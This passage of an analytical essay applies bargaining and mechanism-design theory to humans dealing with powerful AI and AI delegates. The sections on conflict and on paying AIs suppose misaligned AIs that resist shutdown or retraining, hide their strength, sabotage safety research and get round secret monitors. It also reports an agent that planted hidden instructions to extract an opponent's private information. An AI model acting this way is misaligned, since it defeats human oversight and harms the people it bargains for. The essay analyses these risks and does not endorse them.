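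A secret about strength can matter more, but it is even harder to use. Suppose that hidden mines around the deposit would raise the state's chance of winning to 25%. The state would then expect 20 from a fight and the AI 73, so any settlement would give the state between 20 and 27. But if the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that the mines exist, its best plan is to offer almost nothing and fight if the state refuses. It would average 97.3, compared with 80 if it offered 20. The AI would offer 20 only if it thought the mines were more than 74% likely to exist.

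A state with mines would like to prove that they exist, but the proof might show the AI how to clear them. The AI cannot rely on a state's word alone, because a state without mines also has reason to claim that it has them. Fearon considers private information of this kind, combined with the incentive to misrepresent it, one of the two main reasons rational states go to war.

The table shows what the state can get in a settlement when both sides know the facts. In every row, the state loses 5 if it fights.

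| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | State gets between |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 15 and 22 |
| 95% | 2 | 0 and 7 |
| 95% | 20 | 0 and 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0 and 0.2 |

The state's best possible share equals its chance of winning plus the AI's losses from fighting, so the state gains far more by raising those losses than by hiding its resolve. The losses also have to be judged against the value of the prize. Britain could have defeated Iceland's coastguard, but it would have lost far more in a real war with an ally than the fish were worth.

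### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Fearon's other main reason for war, which does not involve secrets, is that a side that is becoming stronger cannot always bind itself to treat the other side well later. Suppose that people and an AI are dividing 100 a year for ten years. If people fought today, they would have a 60% chance of winning all 1,000 and would lose 20 in the fighting either way, so they expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 20 = 580. The AI offers them 60 a year, or 600 in total, which both sides would prefer to a fight.

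But next year the AI will have a 95% chance of winning a fight, and would lose only 2 by fighting. It could then fight for the remaining 900, so it would not have to leave people more than 47. Even if it gives them everything this year, people can count on no more than 147 in total. They would do better to fight now, unless something makes the AI's promise binding. More information would not help, since both sides already understand the problem perfectly.

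Choosing to fight would be harder than it looks from the numbers, because no single body decides for humanity, and each government or company may hope that others will bear the losses. If they wait, they will get worse terms next year. An AI that expects people to attack also has a reason to strike first or hide its strength until it no longer needs an agreement.

### What theft and coercion can obtain

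A secret price limit is of little use against a side that can take the goods without paying, and keys can be stolen. Know-how is harder to seize because it depends on a living person's cooperation.

Suppose 20 of the deposit's value of 100 depends on local engineers who would refuse to work for a conqueror. The AI would gain only 80 by winning, so it expects 0.95 × 80 − 2 = 74 from a fight. It can then leave the state up to 26 without doing worse than fighting, compared with 7 before. Indispensable knowledge therefore raises the state's maximum payoff by much more than a secret about resolve raised its average payoff. The engineers can be open about having this knowledge, as long as they can withhold it.

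The AI might try to coerce the engineers instead. In 1984 the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that slave owners relied more on pain where work needed brute effort, and more on rewards where it needed care. An overseer can see whether someone is digging, but a skilled worker can do a delicate job badly without anyone knowing why. So the engineers' private information about their work would give them some protection from threats. A far more capable AI could weaken this protection by monitoring the work closely enough to tell deliberate mistakes from honest ones, or by learning to do the job itself.

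### Would an AI prefer to trade?

In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because we can't explain what we want or make agreements with them. Ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning narrow cracks or chasing away other insects, and they could agree to leave our kitchens, which would save us the trouble of killing them. She challenges the common claim that a superintelligent AI would have no more reason to trade with humans than humans have to trade with ants, because an AI that speaks human languages would be able to communicate and make agreements with us.

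Trade may not be worthwhile even when both sides can talk. Workers who understand every instruction can still cost more to manage than they produce. People could give horses simple instructions, but they owned them instead of trading with them, and largely stopped keeping them for work once engines became cheaper. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Grace's argument shows that the comparison with ants is a poor reason to rule out trade, but not that an AI would pay people enough to live well.

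Economists usually reply by citing comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything can still gain by leaving them the tasks in which its lead is smallest, because its own time and computing power are limited. But this argument assumes people keep their land, energy and other resources. Suppose people's work is worth 8 to the AI, but the AI could use their resources to produce output worth 50. The AI would profit from trade, but it might profit more from taking the resources.

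In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that trade could help humans and powerful AIs avoid conflict. They argue that treating these AIs as property could trap both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace. An AI whose goals differ from those of humans has reason to resist them because they could shut it down or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Small, repeated trades would then give both sides something to lose by fighting.

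Fearon's model shows how this could help. If peaceful trade is worth 8 to the AI and a fight would end that trade, the AI loses 10 by fighting instead of 2, and the most the state can get rises from 7 to 15. The benefit depends on future trade, so it shrinks if the AI expects to need people less each year. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would be most useful while the two sides are close enough in power that both fear a fight and can still supply something valuable.

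The rights could shorten that period, because an AI that can own property can also buy chips, hire people and invest, and might become strong enough to ignore human courts. Denying it those rights would not necessarily be safer, since it would then have less to gain from obeying the law. But contracts alone do not ensure that a side that is growing stronger will keep its promises, because somebody still has to be able to enforce them.

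### Commitments that humans cannot match

AIs may be better than people at making binding commitments, including threats. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that each choose a program before bargaining. The program determines what an AI will demand and what it will do if talks fail, and it can depend on the other side's program. If one AI locks in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other 70%, they cannot agree, and may walk away or fight, depending on their programs.

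In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI called Alice demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Against Alice, a person who would predictably give in would get nothing, while a person whose response Alice could not predict might get half. Alice's uncertainty about the person's resolve would then help the person a great deal, whereas the gain in the mineral example was small. It would also be dangerous, because Alice would fight someone who held out for more than half.

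DiGiovanni also notes that an AI might deliberately stop listening for the other side's commitments. An early threat gains nothing if its target commits before hearing it. A person or government could try this too, but if neither side is listening, they may make incompatible commitments. Humans may also be unable to convince an AI that they have stopped listening, or that they will keep their word afterwards.

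The model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information in Fearon's sense. DiGiovanni expects both assumptions to fail in reality but doubts that this would generally change which measures against conflict between AIs are most promising. That may be right for two AIs that can inspect each other's programs, but it is less safe to assume for a person facing an AI, because the AI may be able to predict the person's behaviour while the person cannot verify the AI's.

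### Paying an AI that has its own secrets

For now, humans can shut down most AIs, so an AI whose goals differ from its developer's may be the weaker party. It may have valuable private information, such as what its real goals are or how its copies sabotaged safety research. Some safety researchers propose compensating AIs for revealing such information. A developer might promise a retired model some resources in return for checking its copies' past work for sabotage.

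Such an AI would face the same problem as an inventor trying to sell an idea. If it admits to having different goals, the developer learns the most important part of its secret and can retrain it without giving anything in return. A sealed negotiation, with everything deleted if the talks fail, might help, as in the proposal for selling the boiler method. The AI would also have to trust that the negotiation was not a test designed to catch it.

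The developer also has secrets. If an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of seizing control, it may ask for more than it would if it knew the chance was only 5%. Showing it the hidden safeguards could lead it to ask for less, but would also show it what to get around. Stronger security reduces what the developer must offer, even if the AI knows about it, because it worsens the AI's alternative to a deal. If a monitoring system works only while it is secret, the developer must choose between using it to catch the AI and using it to bargain.

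Trust may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. A company can promise money, but it has no authority to promise an AI part of humanity's future resources, and a later government could cancel the promise. People also cannot easily check whether an AI has given up plans to seize power. Information they can verify at once, such as the location of hidden sabotage, is therefore easier to buy than good behaviour years later. Offering payment may also encourage AIs to invent threats or exaggerate how dangerous they are.

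Rapid AI progress could leave little time for any of these deals. A developer may see no reason to compensate an AI for cooperating while the developer's controls work well. If the next model can escape those controls, it may have no reason to accept what the developer can offer.

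## Which rules keep private information valuable to the weaker side?

Unlike Iceland and Panama when they faced stronger states, a person dealing with an AI agent usually has a court that can make the stronger side obey, and a government can set the rules under which the two bargain. The fixed price in the camera sale was one such rule. It let the seller decide correctly without guessing what the agent believed or planned. Economists call rules strategy-proof if honesty is every participant's best strategy, whatever the others do.

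Suppose a technician and two AI agents submit sealed bids for a second-hand drill. The drill is worth $80 to the technician, and $60 and $30 to the agents' clients. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, the technician wins, pays $60 and gains $20. Any other bid above $60 would give the technician the same result, and a bid below $60 would lose the drill. If one agent had bid $90, the technician could have won only by paying $90 for something worth $80.

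The technician's best bid is therefore $80 in every case. An agent that predicts this perfectly gains nothing, because to win it would have to pay $80 for a drill worth $60 to its client. Prediction would help in an ordinary sealed auction, where winners pay their own bids. If there are three bidders and all values between $0 and $100 are equally likely, the textbook bid is two thirds of one's value, or about $53 for the technician. An agent that expected this could bid $54, win, and gain $6 for its client.

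The technician still needs to keep the $80 secret from the seller, who could otherwise set a minimum price of $79. The method also needs several bidders. For one buyer and one seller, Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that if no outsider contributes money, the only strategy-proof rules are essentially those that set a price neither side can influence.

### Boston's honest families

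From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 students to public schools by a method that was not strategy-proof. It gave out places based on first choices before considering second choices, so a family that listed a popular school first and didn't get in could find its second choice already full.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, studied what happens under this method when some families are honest and others strategic. In one example, three schools have one place each. An honest family prefers school A, then B, then C, and its child has first claim to B. Two strategic families like B best. One expects to miss out on B, so it lists A first and gets it because its claim to A is stronger than the honest family's. The other lists B first and gets it because the honest family listed B second, which leaves the honest child at C.

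Boston replaced this method with deferred acceptance, in which every place stays provisional until the end. In the example, A rejects the honest child, who then applies to B and displaces the student B had provisionally accepted. Families can safely list their true favourites because trying for a popular school does not weaken their claim to the next one on their list.

Under the old method, nearly 20% of students between 2000 and 2004 listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of those students got none of the schools they had listed. A group of about 180 well-informed parents advised its members to pair a popular first choice with a safer second. Its leader opposed replacing the old method. This may be because, in the model, strategic families do at least as well under the old method as under the new one in the equilibrium that is best for them.

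But not all honest families gain from a strategy-proof method. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, found that when schools give many students equal priority, many honest students can prefer the old method, while many strategic students can prefer the new, strategy-proof one. Strategy-proof rules protect people from losing out through bad reasoning, but they do not guarantee anyone a better school.

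### Rules that are easy to trust

People often bid badly in strategy-proof auctions because they cannot see that honesty is safe. In the sealed auction, a bid of $90 might win the drill for $60 against some rival bids, while an honest bid of $80 might lose against others. To see that $90 is no better, the technician has to notice that $80 would also win whenever $90 wins at a price below $80.

An ascending auction makes this easier. The price rises from zero until one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival quit. With the price at $50, the technician gets nothing by quitting and can do no worse by staying in until $80. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) formalises this difference by defining a strategy as obviously dominant if, wherever another strategy first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result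 of continuing. Someone who cannot work through what each opponent might do can still recognise such a strategy as safe.

Li tested this on 144 people in groups of four. After five rounds of practice, the closing price in sealed second-price auctions still differed from the correct one by $4.99 on average, compared with $1.77 in ascending auctions. In another game, players with different priority ranks divided four small money prizes. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% of games ended with the wrong allocation, although the right list just put the prizes in order of value. When players took turns picking a prize, 7% did.

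Explaining sealed bidding in small steps might also make it easier. According to *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), a bidder can find the best bid by comparing each whole-dollar bid with the next. Raising a bid from $70 to $71 matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly $70, in which case the technician gains $10. If the highest rival bid is $81, raising the bid from $81 to $82 loses the technician $1, and otherwise it makes no difference. The technician should therefore raise the bid to $80 and stop there.

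AI delegates can make the same mistakes as people. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older models, including GPT-4o, bid for items worth up to $49. In sealed second-price auctions, the models bid between $0.50 and $5.30 too little on average, often because they applied the logic of auctions where winners pay their own bids. An ascending auction cut the average shortfall to between $0.10 and $1.20. Asking the models to think about their opponents raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93. This fits the theory, since bidders in these auctions don't need to predict what others will do. More capable models bid close to their true values, so a person with a good delegate may not need the simpler ascending format.

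### Who runs the auction?

The technician's honest bid is safe only if the seller charges the second-highest bid. A dishonest seller could invent a rival bid of $79, and a technician who sees only their own bid and the final price could not tell. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, suggested fear of such cheating as one reason people seldom use sealed second-price auctions.

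The ascending auction also offers some protection against a dishonest seller. Li proved that a rule is obviously strategy-proof exactly when an organiser can run it by making each participant only promises that the participant can check. The seller could still place false bids to raise the price, but would risk exceeding the technician's limit and losing the sale. If the second-to-last bidder quits at $60, and the seller knows only that values range from $0 to $100, raising the price to $70 would lose the sale a quarter of the time and bring in $52.50 on average, less than the $60 from stopping there. A seller that had inferred the technician's $80 limit could safely raise the price to $79, so the auction protects the technician from dishonesty only while the limit stays secret.

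*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that when the auctioneer's costs are private, no sealed one-shot auction can be both the most profitable and safe from cheating by the auctioneer, although an ascending auction can. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) proposes a way around this that uses cryptography and a second round. Bidders first lock in hidden bids and reveal them later, so the auctioneer cannot invent a rival bid after seeing the real ones.

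An honest bid can also hurt the bidder later. If the technician needs another drill next month, a seller that kept a record of the $80 bid could set a minimum price of $79, and the technician's gain would fall from $20 to $1. Rothkopf and colleagues considered this an especially important reason why bidders avoid bidding honestly. An ascending auction reveals less about the winner, because it stops at $60 and the seller learns only that the technician would have paid at least that much. Sealed auctions would need a rule requiring the organiser to delete every bid, including the winner's, and someone to check that this happens.

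The stronger side may also decline to take part. When someone else set the price at 75 in the camera sale, the AI agent still gained 18.8 on average. The agent would accept that rule if this seller had the only camera available, since it would otherwise gain nothing. But if it could gain 20 by buying an equally good camera elsewhere for 80, it would do that instead. A rule that gives the weaker side a larger share therefore has to cover the agent's other suppliers too, or let the agent gain more than it would by buying from them.

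### When silence gives the secret away

A government can also try to protect a secret by giving people the right not to disclose it. That right may not help them if others choose to disclose. Suppose five equally qualified job applicants earned $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000 in their last jobs, and an employer offers each of them its best estimate of their previous salary. If nobody discloses, the employer offers everyone the average, $60,000.

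The two highest earners can do better by showing their payslips. The employer then knows that the other three earned $50,000 on average, so the applicant who earned $60,000 also shows a payslip. The remaining two earned $45,000 on average, so the applicant who earned $50,000 does the same. Only the lowest earner stays silent, and the employer can work out that salary exactly. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this process, called unravelling, in 1981.

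Unravelling depends on easy, reliable proof. If applicants could only state a salary, everyone would say $80,000 and the employer would learn nothing. If some applicants had no payslip to show, silence would be less revealing. AI delegates could remove both obstacles by fetching verified records within seconds, so a right to silence may protect people less as they spread.

Secrecy about a price limit is less likely to unravel than secrecy about a salary. If a buyer makes a single final offer, a camera seller who proved that their cost was exactly 70 would be offered 70 and gain nothing, so sellers have little reason to prove their exact cost.

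### Salary history

Since 2016, more than 20 American states have stopped employers from asking applicants what they used to earn. James Bessen, Erich Denk and Chen Meng compared workers who changed jobs in states with and without such bans. After a ban, job changers' pay rose by about 5%, with larger gains for women (8%) and Black workers (13%). Employers also began to state pay in job advertisements more often, so part of the gain may have come from this added information rather than from keeping applicants' past pay private.

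In 2020, Amanda Agan, Bo Cowgill and Laura Gee asked American workers whether they would disclose their salary under a ban. About 25% said they would disclose it whether or not anyone asked, 58% only if asked, and 17% never, so unravelling was far from complete. But the researchers later found that men were more likely than women to volunteer their salaries, especially if they believed other candidates were doing so, which could reduce the bans' benefit to women.

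In one experiment, recruiters assessed job applications with randomly varied salary disclosures. They offered more to candidates who disclosed higher salaries. They rated silent candidates lower on quality and bargaining position, although they penalised silent women less than silent men. Such negative inferences from silence drive unravelling, and a ban on asking about salaries does not prevent them.

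Other estimates also suggest that the bans help. Benjamin Hansen and Drew McNichols found that the bans raised women's earnings relative to men's by about 1%. Their figure covers all workers, most of whom had not recently changed jobs, so it does not contradict the larger gains that Bessen and colleagues reported.

Moshe Barach and John Horton ran a cleaner test in an online labour market, randomly hiding applicants' past pay from some employers. These employers considered more applicants and hired people whose past wages were 13% lower on average. When the two sides bargained, the workers got better deals. The platform, rather than each applicant, controlled the verified records, which presumably made unravelling harder. A right to withhold information seems to work better when individuals can't easily opt out of it.

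### Personalised prices

Shoppers have a similar problem when sellers infer how much they would pay. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a retail trade group's free-speech challenge. A business that uses an algorithm to set an individual's price from their personal data must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The Act's exceptions include ride-hailing firms that use a passenger's location only to calculate the fare.

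The European Union has required a similar notice since 2022. Neither rule stops the seller from charging the price. The notice does not show what the seller inferred or what it charges anyone else, so a shopper cannot tell whether the price is unusually high. It mainly helps people who can shop elsewhere, and it may do little for them if every shop displays the same notice.

China's 2021 law on personal information forbids businesses to use automated decisions to impose unreasonable price differences, though officials and courts have to decide what is unreasonable. Some American laws ban particular uses of data outright. Since 2008, health insurers have not been allowed to base premiums on genetic tests. Since 2014, insurers selling individual plans have had to ignore health altogether, and may vary premiums only by age, location, tobacco use and family size.

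A ban on using private information prevents unravelling, which a ban on asking for it cannot do. If an insurer may not use test results, a healthy customer who shows a clean one gets no discount, so others have no reason to worry about staying silent. Salary-history laws differ on whether employers may use what applicants volunteer. California allows it if the applicant disclosed the salary without prompting, which leaves applicants a reason to volunteer it.

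Bans on use also have drawbacks. In the camera sale, stopping an AI agent from inferring costs would raise sellers' average gain, but many sellers with high costs would no longer find a buyer. A firm may also guess a banned fact from permitted ones, so a cap on prices, like ZipRecruiter's, can be more reliable. A regulator can check a cap by looking at the prices, without knowing how a far more capable AI arrived at them.

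### What would a loyal agent owe its client?

A person who bargains through an AI delegate also needs rules for the delegate. Colliander, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms about this and has considered asking users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check back with its client and how suspicious it should be of other agents. It declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) ("No need to haggle for yourself in future?").

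Instructions alone, such as a duty of loyalty, may not make up for a weak delegate. *Project Swap* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in September, in which Claude agents swapped books for 201 employees. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and half to try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to a more powerful one made about six times as much difference.

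The agents struggled mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its client's 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So a client who wants a good result may have to tell the agent a great deal, which makes a duty of confidentiality more important. The researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients, and suggest that agents may need certification and a test of whether they understand the client.

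Human agents such as estate agents and lawyers owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to put the client's interests first. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* proposes applying these duties to AI agents. It mentions a viral video in which an AI assistant was asked to buy a loaf of bread for $5 and, after polite haggling, ended up with a price of $400. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* finds that existing law does not settle whether AI agents owe such duties. The terms of all four consumer AI products it surveyed left users, including paying subscribers, to bear the risk of relying on the output.

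Duties would be most valuable where clients cannot see what went wrong. A leaked limit would be at least as hard for a client to spot as the worse prices that went unnoticed in Project Deal. Other parties may also deliberately try to make an agent leak. Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and that in one of them an agent planted hidden instructions to make its opponent reveal private information. A duty of confidentiality would let the client bring a claim against the agent's provider, but only if the client discovered the leak.

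### May a business refuse to deal with an agent?

A delegate can help its client only if the other side will deal with it. In March 2026, an American federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from using Amazon's site, at least while the case continued. Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* reports that the court found the agent may have broken a federal law against hacking because Amazon had forbidden the access, even though the agent's users had authorised it. If that reasoning holds, a customer's permission is not enough to let an agent use a shopping site that has banned it.

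Retailers disagree about whether banning agents is good business. Walmart lets people buy its products inside ChatGPT and Gemini, while Amazon does not allow purchases through outside assistants, according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*. A large seller has reason to exclude software that compares its prices with competitors' prices. Customers who dislike haggling would presumably lose the most from a ban.

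Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells AI negotiation to car buyers, told Kern (2026, *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*) that a dealer who would give a person a written price should need a strong reason to withhold it from that person's agent. But Shefska would not force every business to negotiate with every agent, and accepts that dealers need to check whether a customer has authorised one. Shefska expects competition to do much to make dealers accept agents, because a dealer that welcomes them can win customers from one that does not. This is plausible for cars, which many dealers sell, but less so for a marketplace that most sellers and buyers cannot avoid.

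Meta and the AI company Sierra have announced a protocol that could let businesses recognise authorised agents. A business could also use that identification to charge the agents' clients more or show them fewer offers. A right to send an agent would therefore need a second rule that stops businesses from treating the agent's client worse than other customers.

### Making the rules stick

Most of these rules depend on an authority that can find violations and punish whoever is responsible. Suppose a shop earns an extra $10 per sale by secretly personalising its prices in New York. With a penalty of $1,000 per violation, breaking the law is profitable if the chance of punishment is below 1%. Personalised prices are hard to detect because each customer sees only their own. Regulators could send thousands of AI test shoppers with different histories and compare the prices they are offered, though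 a very capable seller might learn to recognise them.

The authority must also know whom to punish. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of whether responsibility for a deal between agents lies with the organisation that deployed the agent, the company that supplied the AI or the person who wrote its instructions. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to PYMNTS. Companies can agree among themselves who will pay, but such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. Britain's competition authority had so far concentrated on research into AI agents, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*.

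These rules all work through people and companies that have money, licences or liberty to lose. If no authority could bind an AI, and its owner was out of reach or no longer in control, the AI could still announce a second-price auction, invite honest bids and then charge the technician $80.
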